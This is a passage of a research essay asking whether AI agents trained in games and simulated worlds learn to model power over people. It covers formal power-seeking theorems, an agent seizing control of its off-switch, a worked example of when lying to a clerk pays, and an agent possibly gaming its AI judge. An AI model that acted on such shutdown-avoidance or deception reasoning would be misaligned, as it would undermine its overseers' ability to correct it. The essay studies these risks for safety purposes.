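For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that can achieve longer sequences of subgoals must therefore have more accurate models. When n is 1, the bound doesn't usefully limit the error. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

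They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose randomly and see only part of the environment, and weakened the requirement of generality.

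Other assumptions matter more for questions about power. The theorem assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, which means nobody can switch it off for good. It also assumes that the probabilities are fixed, so people can't become warier after being deceived unless the state includes everything they remember. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With n at 201 and a failure rate of 10%, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. An agent could stay within that error while treating the event as impossible, and in many training worlds an attempt to shut the agent down would be at least that rare.

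Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. This leaves a gap between their result and premise 3.

### What premise 3 gains

The theorem guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that could achieve varied, many-step goals in Minecraft would have to encode how Minecraft works, but it might know nothing about offices or governments. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result on adaptation to show that even adapting to a changed environment can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

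The paper also suggests that its result could explain how abilities such as reasoning about others' intentions arise without a complicated social life. The goals in its proof are simple navigation choices for a single agent, which counts against the idea that only rivalry can produce a world model. But an agent that had always been alone would have no rivals in its model, so rivalry, or at least the presence of others, may still be necessary for a model of power.

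Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on premise 2. If a training world included people whose options the agent could change, and its goals regularly required changing those options over many steps, there would be good reason to expect a competent agent to encode how such changes work. None of the worlds in the earlier sections is close to meeting these conditions. The hide-and-seek agents had a single objective per team, and XLand's goals are conditions to satisfy in no particular order, which is roughly the case where n is 1. DreamerV3 has a model by design, so the theorem isn't needed to show that it has one, but its Minecraft model covers blocks, tools and up to about 30 kinds of creature.

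Generated worlds could supply some of what is missing. Hafner and colleagues describe Genie 3's training data as diverse real video and games, and footage of people shows how they behave, such as who gives way to whom in a corridor. Genie 4 adds speech and the knowledge in the Gemini models. No one has tested how accurately its characters imitate real people under pressure or when offered a bribe. If an agent not itself trained on human data learned to manipulate these characters, its skill would come partly from the human data behind them, as it would with a curriculum written by a language model.

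Another obstacle is that the simulations are short, while Carlsmith's definition covers keeping power as well as gaining it. In a two-minute simulation, an agent could learn that a guard accepts a bribe, but not whether he asks for more the following week or reports the agent to his superior.

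## Agents that bring knowledge from human data

The rival account is that a pretrained model gets its strategic knowledge from what people have written about governments, money, persuasion and computers, and that training environments mainly teach it to act on that knowledge. For example, plenty of novels and court reports describe bribed guards who ask for more the following week, but a two-minute simulation is too short to include this.

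Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made a version of this case in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep". His own project at the time was an agent that learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it came far too early, because an agent that presses keys mostly at random hardly ever earns a reward. Suppose a task gives a reward only after five particular key presses in a row on a 96-key keyboard. Random key presses would succeed about once in 8 billion (96⁵) attempts. A model that can read the menu on the screen has far better odds, and developers now build such agents on top of language models.

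Karpathy thinks pretraining gives a model two separate things, knowledge and the ability to learn from its prompt. He suspects that the knowledge sometimes holds agents back, since they do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. Patel raised the opposing view of Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, that animals make sense of the world without any text. Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution built the ability in, and he called pretraining a "crappy evolution" that engineers can carry out. Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. But strategic awareness requires the knowledge too, so a model that had only learned how to learn would still have to learn about people from some source.

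### How SIMA 2 learned to act

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is useful evidence because its developers tested the underlying language model before teaching it to play. The first SIMA learned more than 600 simple skills in commercial video games, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to the announcement *SIMA 2* (2025). It learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary in its gameplay recordings.

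*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. The agent receives video frames and an instruction, and it writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there.

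Its training used three kinds of experience:

1. **Human play.** Most of the data consists of recordings of people playing, with their keyboard and mouse actions. In some sessions one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so that the instruction really did cause the actions.
2. **Synthetic reasoning.** The recordings don't include what the players were thinking. Gemini Pro, a larger model, therefore wrote suitable reasoning and dialogue for a small set of good examples.
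3. **Reinforcement learning.** Each task has a starting state, an instruction and a program that checks for success. The agent earns reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the scene.

The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini pretraining data, so that the model would forget less of what it already knew.

SIMA 2 got both its knowledge and its initial ability to play from human data. Reinforcement learning then improved that ability.

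### Results in familiar and new games

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. SIMA 2 was still noticeably weaker at combat and gathering resources.

The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 on two games held out of training, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of 50 task types, which is not the same as a 52% success rate. The first SIMA managed only two types, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warns against reading much into the comparison with people, because the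 people tended to run out of time, whereas the agents explored badly.

The SIMA Team attributes much of the improvement in Minecraft to Gemini's general knowledge. This is plausible, but SIMA 2 also differs from its predecessor in its training data and use of reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would be to give the same training to a network that had not been pretrained on text.

Testing the knowledge without the training is more informative. The team gave unmodified Gemini models the tasks from the ten training environments and put considerable effort into the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks. Pro, the more capable model, succeeded on 7.0%, a gain of less than four percentage points. So knowledge did not by itself produce competent action, at least with a keyboard and mouse. The models may still have known what to do. An agent that recognises a campfire and tries to reach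 it will fail if it can't judge how far to move the mouse.

Learning to act also had a cost. The SIMA Team compared the trained agent with the original model on three tests, and the figures are changes relative to the original model's score:

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
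| Difficult science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The final agent scored about 15% lower than the original model on the mathematics test. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, but those in mathematics and science seem larger than that. Most of the loss in those two subjects came from supervised training, in which the model imitates examples. Similarly, in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised training lowered language models' scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. But SIMA 2's loss in programming doubled during reinforcement learning.

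This complicates the rival account, since training a model to use its knowledge can also erode some of it. The three tests don't cover history, politics or persuasion, so the effect of this training on knowledge of power is unknown.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new game without more human recordings. Given the current situation, one Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably manage. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The next version of the agent trains on the stored attempts and their scores.

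The SIMA Team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. The initial agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. But these scores came from a Gemini judge like the one that supplied the rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to get high scores from the judge rather than to do the tasks better.

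A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Gemini also chose the tasks, and when people afterwards directed the agent through the early stages of the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. After the team ran the loop in city scenes generated by Genie 3, the agent also improved at most of its test tasks in natural landscapes.

The developers steered the task setter with a prompt. For ASKA, they told it to concentrate on gathering, crafting, building and menus. ASKA also lets players recruit villagers and assign them jobs, and a different prompt could have made the agent practise managing them. If a game contains characters worth influencing, whether premise 2 holds in a system like this may depend on a few sentences of instructions.

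### Minecraft as a programming task

A language model does not always need practice in a game before it can play well, despite SIMA 2's poor untuned baseline. In an October 2026 experiment, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu gave four general-purpose coding agents a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

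Each agent acted by writing a short program, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the iron within 16 blocks, and a software library called Mineflayer carried it out. The agent then received text about its position, health and inventory, or an error message, and wrote another program. It never saw the game's images. Nobody assigned the agents roles or gave them a strategy.

In one episode, an agent worked out roughly where to find an underground stronghold, which players have to reach to finish the game. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when thrown. The agent threw two from different places, recorded their directions and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the right room, in a stronghold more than a kilometre from the team's base. The behaviour of the Eyes and triangulation are both well documented in human writing, and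 the agent combined them in a working program.

The conditions were very different from SIMA 2's:

| | SIMA 2 in Minecraft | Gemini 4 team |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Video frames | Text with exact positions of blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock |
| Actions | Keys and mouse | Programs, with software that plans routes |
| Task | One short task at a time | The whole game |
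| Memory | A limited recent history | Lasting notes, some of them shared by all four agents |

The shared notes probably helped a lot. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. All four agents later wrote programs that included a helper function with the fix, 655 programs in total. The team kept the lesson even when an agent died or its working context filled up.

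Faldor and colleagues also set the game to Easy, which makes monsters do less damage and prevents death from hunger. That must have helped a team of agents that died so often. But two community projects had recently beaten the dragon under other conditions. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used Peaceful difficulty and a map chosen in advance.

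Gemini 4 Argon is also a newer model than the one inside SIMA 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, though Faldor and colleagues say that playing from images with a keyboard and mouse is still much harder. They describe a single run and stress that it tested whether an agent could use what it already knew about Minecraft, not whether it could master an unfamiliar game.

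The run is still fairly strong evidence for the rival account. A pretrained model that could act by writing code used its knowledge competently for more than a day, without first practising in Minecraft as SIMA 2 had practised in its own games. The run doesn't show that reading alone was enough, because a model sold as a coding agent has very likely had a great deal of practice at programming tasks. Steep discounting, which makes late benefits nearly worthless to many agents that learn from scratch, didn't stop these agents from working towards a goal a day away, because the instruction named that goal.

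### Thirteen agents on an island

The internet is full of advice on Minecraft. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) studied what a pretrained agent does in a world that nobody has written about. They built a small simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring, and left 13 agents there for 30 hours, each in its own copy. The agents, called Eko, ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and each had a simulated body, text descriptions of its surroundings and files for notes.

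Eko had no task, and whenever it stopped, it received an automatic message to continue. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, so the researchers supplied some of its motivation to explore. Every hour, the island returned to its initial state and Eko lost its working context but kept its files. Its network weights never changed.

The agents climbed hills, built towers, drew pictures with cubes and invented a form of bowling. Cloos and colleagues then gave them four goals, with an hour for each goal, and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island.

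| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

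With twelve cubes, an agent could build only two five-block towers. To build more, it had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, a rule the designers had hidden in the world. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this rule from one agent's notes, it built two towers instead of six, while its results on the other goals stayed the same.

Six agents also discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump inherits the speed of the jump and goes much higher, which the designers hadn't known. One of these agents could land a block on the highest point in 60 seconds, but it took 19 minutes after the technique was deleted from its notes.

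Notes can also do harm when they are wrong or incomplete. One agent wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and didn't get onto one in 30 hours.

Free exploration therefore added local knowledge, meaning facts about this island that no pretraining data could contain. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *PriorZero* that a language model's fixed knowledge cannot adapt directly to how a particular environment behaves. The island study doesn't show that free exploration beats assigned practice, because the comparison agents had no time on the island. According to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu was impressed but thought there was still too little evidence about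 the cognition behind the behaviour.

On the island, the environment supplied the knowledge and the pretrained model already had the skills of experimenting and taking notes, which almost reverses the usual division. A model could learn about power in a similar way. It might know from its pretraining text how companies generally work, then learn while working at a particular company who can approve a payment there.

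### Knowing without acting

A model can also fail to use correct information it already has. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model had to choose between options with uncertain payoffs. It first used a standard rule to calculate which option was worth trying next. Its reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often chose a different option from the one it had calculated.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured such failures in a small grid world where a language model has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap for an action a is

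R = maxₐ′ E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

Here V is the value of the state that an action leads to, and E is the average over the states the model might believe it is in. Suppose a model is 80% confident that it has the key. Going to the door is worth 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't, while searching for the key is worth 0.5 either way. Going to the door is then worth 0.8 on average, so a model that searches instead has a gap of 0.3.

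When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to act without reasoning first, the average gap was 0.47, compared with 0.27 after reasoning. The model's estimated beliefs also became less precise, so reasoning apparently helped it use its information rather than improve it. But the inferred values are rough. Even after reasoning, they predicted only 45% of the model's actions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

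Researchers disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning can do more than close such gaps. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that pretraining limits what a model can do and that later training only brings out abilities it already has. Its main evidence is that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples greatly improved a model's reasoning.

One way to test whether reinforcement learning extends a model's range is to give the model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 10%, the chance of success in 32 attempts is 97%. Training that raises p to 50% therefore makes the model far more reliable on a single attempt but hardly changes its chance of success in 32. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning improved success both on a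 single attempt and over 32 attempts, which suggests that it can sometimes extend a model's range.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that what a model needs from training depends on its starting point. If it already produces full solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it has the component skills but never combines them, it needs help combining them. If it lacks the components, it has to acquire them first. A pretrained model that can explain how people gain power and can also plan a long project would be in one of the first two positions. It might need little training to start using its knowledge of power in its plans, and the training environment might not have to teach it anything new about people.

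### The missing test of power over people

None of these studies tests whether an agent plans with a model of power over people. The reported SIMA 2 tasks mostly involve moving around, handling objects, fighting and using menus. The four Minecraft agents influenced one another by proposing roles and sending warnings, but they shared a goal and their opponents were monsters. Each Eko agent was alone on its island. An agent could do well in all three settings without understanding what control over people makes possible, even if its language model could write well about the subject.

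Researchers could adapt the SIMA Team's before-and-after comparison to fill this gap. They would ask the same model Carlsmith's two questions, about extra computing power and about resisting shutdown, at three stages: before game training, after it had imitated human play, and after reinforcement learning. At each stage they would also place it in a simulated situation where a good answer would help it reach its goal. If its behaviour improved but its answers stayed the same, that would favour the rival account.

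## Defining power inside a training environment

To test whether an agent understands power over people, researchers need a definition of power that applies inside its training environment. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many agents pursue many objectives, which is too loose to calculate. Three other measures are more exact. The first measures how well an agent could achieve a range of goals, the second how much its actions determine what happens next, and the third how much those actions change another agent's choices.

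### Three measures

POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It is the average of the best results the agent could achieve from its current state s across many possible goals, where each goal is a reward function R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the highest expected return available from s under R, and E_R is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer change where it is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

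Empowerment doesn't involve goals. For a single step, it is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s), with the maximum over p(a)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits the action reveals about the next state. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different next states the agent can reach.

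Social influence concerns other agents' choices. Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare what agent j does after agent k's actual action with what j would do on average if k might have acted differently:

c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) log₂ [p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) / p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

The sum runs over j's possible actions aⱼ, and sⱼ is what j observes. The probability in the denominator averages over every action k might have taken. If j would behave the same way regardless of k's action, the influence is 0.

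POWER and empowerment can rank the same situations differently. Suppose an agent walks through one of two corridors and ends up in one of two rooms. It has more control if it can choose the corridor and the room separately than if each corridor leads to a fixed room. An empowerment measure based only on the final room is 1 bit in both cases. POWER is higher when the choices are separate, because some goals reward a particular combination of corridor and room. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly for this reason, although it requires an assumption about which goals to average over.

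### Four rooms and a switch

Suppose an agent in a hallway can enter any of four rooms, and it stays in the room it enters. A person can switch it off before it moves, and then it stays off. To calculate POWER, let the reward for each room, and for being off, be an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of n such numbers is n/(n + 1).

| The switch | Possible outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
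|---|---|---|---|
| The person always presses it | Off | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 1/2 |
| The person never presses it | Four rooms | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 4/5 |
| The agent controls it | Four rooms or off | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits | 5/6 |

If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, the agent would have 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that took control of the switch from someone certain to use it would go from 0 bits to 2.32, so empowerment does reflect the kind of change that worries safety researchers.

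But the number doesn't show whether the agent represents the person. If a timer worked the switch instead, every figure in the table would be the same. An agent that controls the switch has 2.32 bits whether it holds the key to a locked box or has talked the person into obeying it. The formula also takes the maximum over everything the agent could do, so it describes the agent's situation rather than its policy. When nobody uses the switch, an agent that always enters the first room and an agent that plans carefully both have 2 bits.

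Both measures also count being switched off as just another outcome. Suppose the person presses the switch only when the agent heads for the fourth room. The agent can then end up in one of three rooms or switched off, so it still has 2 bits and a POWER of 4/5, the same as if the person never intervened.

Social influence does reflect this difference. It is 0 if the person always presses the switch or never does, because the agent's action then doesn't affect the person's choice. If the person guards the fourth room and the agent heads for each room equally often, the person presses the switch a quarter of the time. Heading for the fourth room then has an influence of log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits, compared with log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits, for any other room. The agent's most influential action is therefore the one that gets it switched off, so an agent can have a large influence over a person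 without benefiting from it.

POWER also, oddly, assumes that the agent acts optimally. In this sense anyone has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. If nobody used the switch but the agent had discovered only two of the four rooms, this version would give 2/3 instead of 4/5. It reflects what the agent has learned to do, but the agent could have learned all of it without a concept of a person.

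### Influence as a training reward

Jaques and colleagues gave agents in two apple-gathering games an extra reward for social influence. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing directly. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups that learned from the game's reward alone.

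In one Cleanup run, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after apples, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view. This influence helped the others, which gave them a reason to pay attention. But the formula would also reward an agent for blocking or frightening others, as long as their behaviour changed.

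In the basic version, agent k has to act before agent j, so j can't influence k. The training program must also account for j's internal memory to isolate the effect of k's latest action. Later experiments measured influence across time steps, so that every agent could influence every other. In one experiment, each agent learned its own model of how the others behave and used that model to estimate what they would have done if the agent had acted differently.

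The version in which the agent has its own model of the others is more relevant to premise 3 than the basic version, in which the training program can do the comparison and the agent may learn only a habit. With its own model, the agent represents, in a limited way, how its actions affect the others. But it has the model because its designers included one, and the model only has to predict other networks' moves in a simple game.

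Later methods reward other kinds of influence. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures an agent's effect on another agent's next state instead of its next action. The total reward is the team's reward plus α times the sum of these effects, where α sets the weight on influence. According to the paper, an agent can in this way "take control of other interested agents", although the method is meant for cooperation. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the influence of several agents on key parts of the environment. A designer can therefore reward influence over other agents directly, even in a game that wouldn't otherwise reward it.

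### Empowerment and exploration in Crafter

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, *PNAS*, November 2026) compares how people and agents explore. In the study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. They had no set goal and saw no score.

The team also trained 13 agents from scratch on each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. One reward was for visiting a wide variety of states, one was for novelty, and one was for reaching milestones such as making a pickaxe. Adults scored higher than the variety and novelty agents on every measure of exploration. The novelty agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map.

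Among both adults and children, players who reached more milestones also had higher empowerment. The variety of states that players visited rose quickly and then levelled off, but their empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early on, and empowerment later, when players have seen most kinds of state but are still learning to control them.

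The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The team summed empowerment over every state a player had experienced and treated the results of untried actions as unpredictable, which gives low empowerment. Players who had been in more situations and tried more actions in them would tend to get a higher total, whatever their motives. The team trained no agents to seek empowerment because calculating it at scale takes too much computation, so we can't tell from this study whether such a reward would produce better explorers.

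In one respect, the Crafter measure is closer to an agent's knowledge than the four-rooms calculation is, because it uses only the results that each player had seen. But the players' environment had monsters and no other people, so the study is evidence about learning to control things. A player could score very well on the measure without controlling anyone.

### From typical goals to trained agents

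Turner and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. To see what "most" means, suppose an agent values being off at 5 and the four rooms at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it controls the switch, it turns itself off. But if the five values are shuffled in every possible way, the 5 lands on a room in four fifths of the cases, and the agent then stays on. The theorems make this kind of comparison for any set of values. In Pac-Man, for example, policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid immediate death under most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

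The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results tell us much about real agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. An agent may care more about other things than about what power would bring, like Carlsmith's employee who could hack the payment system. POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also have reason to seek it. Turner and colleagues themselves say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

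Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Suppose a designer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states in which the agent counts sheep, the highest of 24 shuffled values lands on one of them in 20 of 24 cases. By the same reasoning as before, most goals now favour Dreamland over the rooms, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. If that conclusion is wrong because the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the original count of rooms was not informative either. Empowerment has a similar weakness, since splitting one state into 20 increases the number of bits. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they described the game's states.

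Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled values may have nothing to do with the values an agent could easily have ended up with. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values gives a possible person, but not one he was likely to become. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes a similar point about designers, who choose rewards with some judgement. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without further assumptions about designers, we can expect agents to share only a few aims: keeping options open, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance.

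One of the two main formal replies, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It shows that the tendency to seek power holds for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's target can readily change its choice. This addresses the complaint that real agents are never optimal, but the argument still relies on counting targets.

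Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the better reply to Thorstad because they account for training. They consider only goals that fit everything the agent did in training. Suppose the agent enters a hallway unlike anything it has seen, and under one such goal it would choose to shut down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a room where the agent can stay gives a new goal under which it avoids shutdown, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly in the room but would get the smaller one only once by shutting down. The agent never saw either state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well. With n such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. For four rooms, that is again four fifths.

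Krakovna and Kramar assume, among other things, that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training, and that the new situation can't lead back to any state from training. The assumption of random choice matters most. Agents do learn unintended goals that fit their training. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. This supports the idea that training doesn't fully determine an agent's goal. But running to the end is a simple goal closely related to the intended one, and a random choice among all compatible goals would usually produce something else.

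So the theorems give a reason to check for shutdown avoidance, but not a probability that a trained agent will show it. Thorstad's optimism rests partly on the moral understanding that language models have learned from human writing. An agent that had learned entirely from scratch in a generated world would lack this source, so this part of his case is weaker for the agents in the four-premise argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It defends the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that this claim often fails to predict behaviour because an agent's options may not be ranked by power at all. According to the paper, the claim is likely to predict behaviour better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

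### Useful, rewarded and understood

Ngo and colleagues distinguish between the claim that many goals give an agent reason to seek power and the claim that training would reinforce such goals. For strategic awareness, a further claim about what the agent represents is necessary:

- **Power is useful in this environment.** Researchers can calculate this from the environment's rules, using POWER or empowerment, before they train anything.
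- **Training rewards getting power.** This depends on the actual reward and on what the agent tries. Controlling the switch might help with most goals, but designers could penalise it, or the agent might never discover how to do it.
- **The agent has a concept of power.** This is a fact about the agent's internal model, and neither the environment's rules nor its reward can establish it.

In hide-and-seek, locking the ramps helped the hiders and training rewarded it, but nobody knows whether they had any concept of control. By contrast, a text model that can explain how coups succeed has learned about power from a training task that gave it no way to gain power over anyone.

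A variation on the four rooms could test whether the agent has a concept of the person. Suppose the agent has learned to ring a bell because the person then leaves the switch alone. The researchers then let the agent see the person walk away and a timer take over the switch. If the agent has learned only that ringing the bell leads to reward, it will probably keep ringing. If it represents the person as the one who decides what happens to the switch, it should stop ringing and look for a way to deal with the timer. The agent's empowerment could be the same in both cases.

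## What an environment must contain to teach power over humans

An agent that learns from scratch can learn to represent a person as controlling a switch only if its training world contains something like a person and something like a switch. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness covers both gaining and keeping power over people, so the world also needs ways to gain and lose that power. The definition further implies that the effects of gaining or losing power must last long enough to matter, that the agent must be able to see them, and that situations must vary enough for a model to work much better than habits.

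### Six ingredients

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse in a simulated port and earns a reward for each crate it ships. A customs clerk checks its forms, rival warehouses compete for the same ships, and a harbour master can close any warehouse. To learn about power in this port, the agent needs six things:

1. People, or faithful stand-ins for them, who respond to what it does. Without them, it could learn the clerk's working hours, much as it might learn the tides, but not how to affect his decisions.
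2. Levers, meaning things that give their holder influence over others. The main ones are money, permissions, information, force and computing power. An agent that never meets one of these can't learn how to get it or what it achieves.
3. People who can correct or stop it. Without the harbour master, it could learn how to gain influence but not how others take it away.
4. Consequences that last long enough to repay the effort of gaining influence. If the port resets every evening, the agent can't learn that the clerk may return a favour months later.
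5. Observations that connect these events. If the clerk discovers a false form but the agent sees only that its crates are late, it may conclude that lateness is random.
6. Enough variation that memorised reactions fail. An agent that always deals with the same clerk could learn to hand over the blue form on Mondays, and it would do as well as an agent that understood him.

A locked gate stops the clerk whatever he thinks about it, but money and permissions work only through other people's decisions. A licence gives the agent an advantage only while the harbour master honours it and the dockers refuse to load unlicensed crates. A world in which force is the only lever would therefore leave out most of how institutions work. The real world has no fixed list of levers to copy, because the skills that confer power can change dramatically with society and technology, as *Is Power-Seeking AI an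 Existential Risk?* points out.

The agent's observations can be incomplete. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a shared survival world for AI agents, each agent sees only what its character can currently observe, plus a record of what it last saw elsewhere, which may be out of date because the world keeps changing. People exercise power with similarly incomplete information. But the agent must see enough to connect the closure of its warehouse with the complaint that led to it.

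### How long is long enough?

The clerk can also show how the length of an episode affects what an agent learns. Suppose an honest form gets half a crate past him per visit on average. A false form gets a whole crate through, but each time there is a one-in-five chance that he finds out afterwards, and then he never lets the agent through again. Let V(n) be the number of crates the agent can expect if it has n visits left, still has the clerk's trust and plays as well as possible. Then V(0) = 0 and

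V(n) = max{½ + V(n − 1), 1 + 0.8 × V(n − 1)}

The first option is honesty and the second is a false form. Lying is better only when V(n − 1) is below 2.5. Since V(1) = 1, V(2) = 1.8, V(3) = 2.44 and V(4) ≈ 2.95, the agent should lie on its last four visits and be honest before that.

In an episode of four visits, the best policy is to lie every time, as it would be if the clerk never found out, so the agent has no reason to learn about trust. In an episode of 20 visits, the best policy is to be honest for the first 16 and lie on the last four. This gets about 11 crates through, compared with about 5 for lying every time. Steep discounting would have much the same effect as a short episode.

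Even the longer episode doesn't guarantee that the agent will model the clerk. If every episode had 20 visits, the agent could memorise "lie from the 17th visit on". Varying the clerk's alertness and the number of visits between episodes would require something closer to an understanding of him.

### Taking ingredients away

If nobody in the port could close the agent's warehouse or otherwise interfere with it, the agent could still learn to hire dockers and win over the clerk. But it would have no basis for answering Carlsmith's second question, about what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

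Minecraft is fairly close to this world. A player who dies returns to its bed, and Faldor and colleagues report that their Gemini agents sometimes jumped into the void on purpose for this reason. At one point, all four did so within six minutes to reset the dragon, which had got stuck. An agent that learned about being stopped only from this game might learn that dying is a convenient way to get back to its bed.

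The agent doesn't strictly need an off-switch of its own, though. It could watch the harbour master close a rival's warehouse instead. This might even teach it more, because an agent can't observe what people do after they switch it off.

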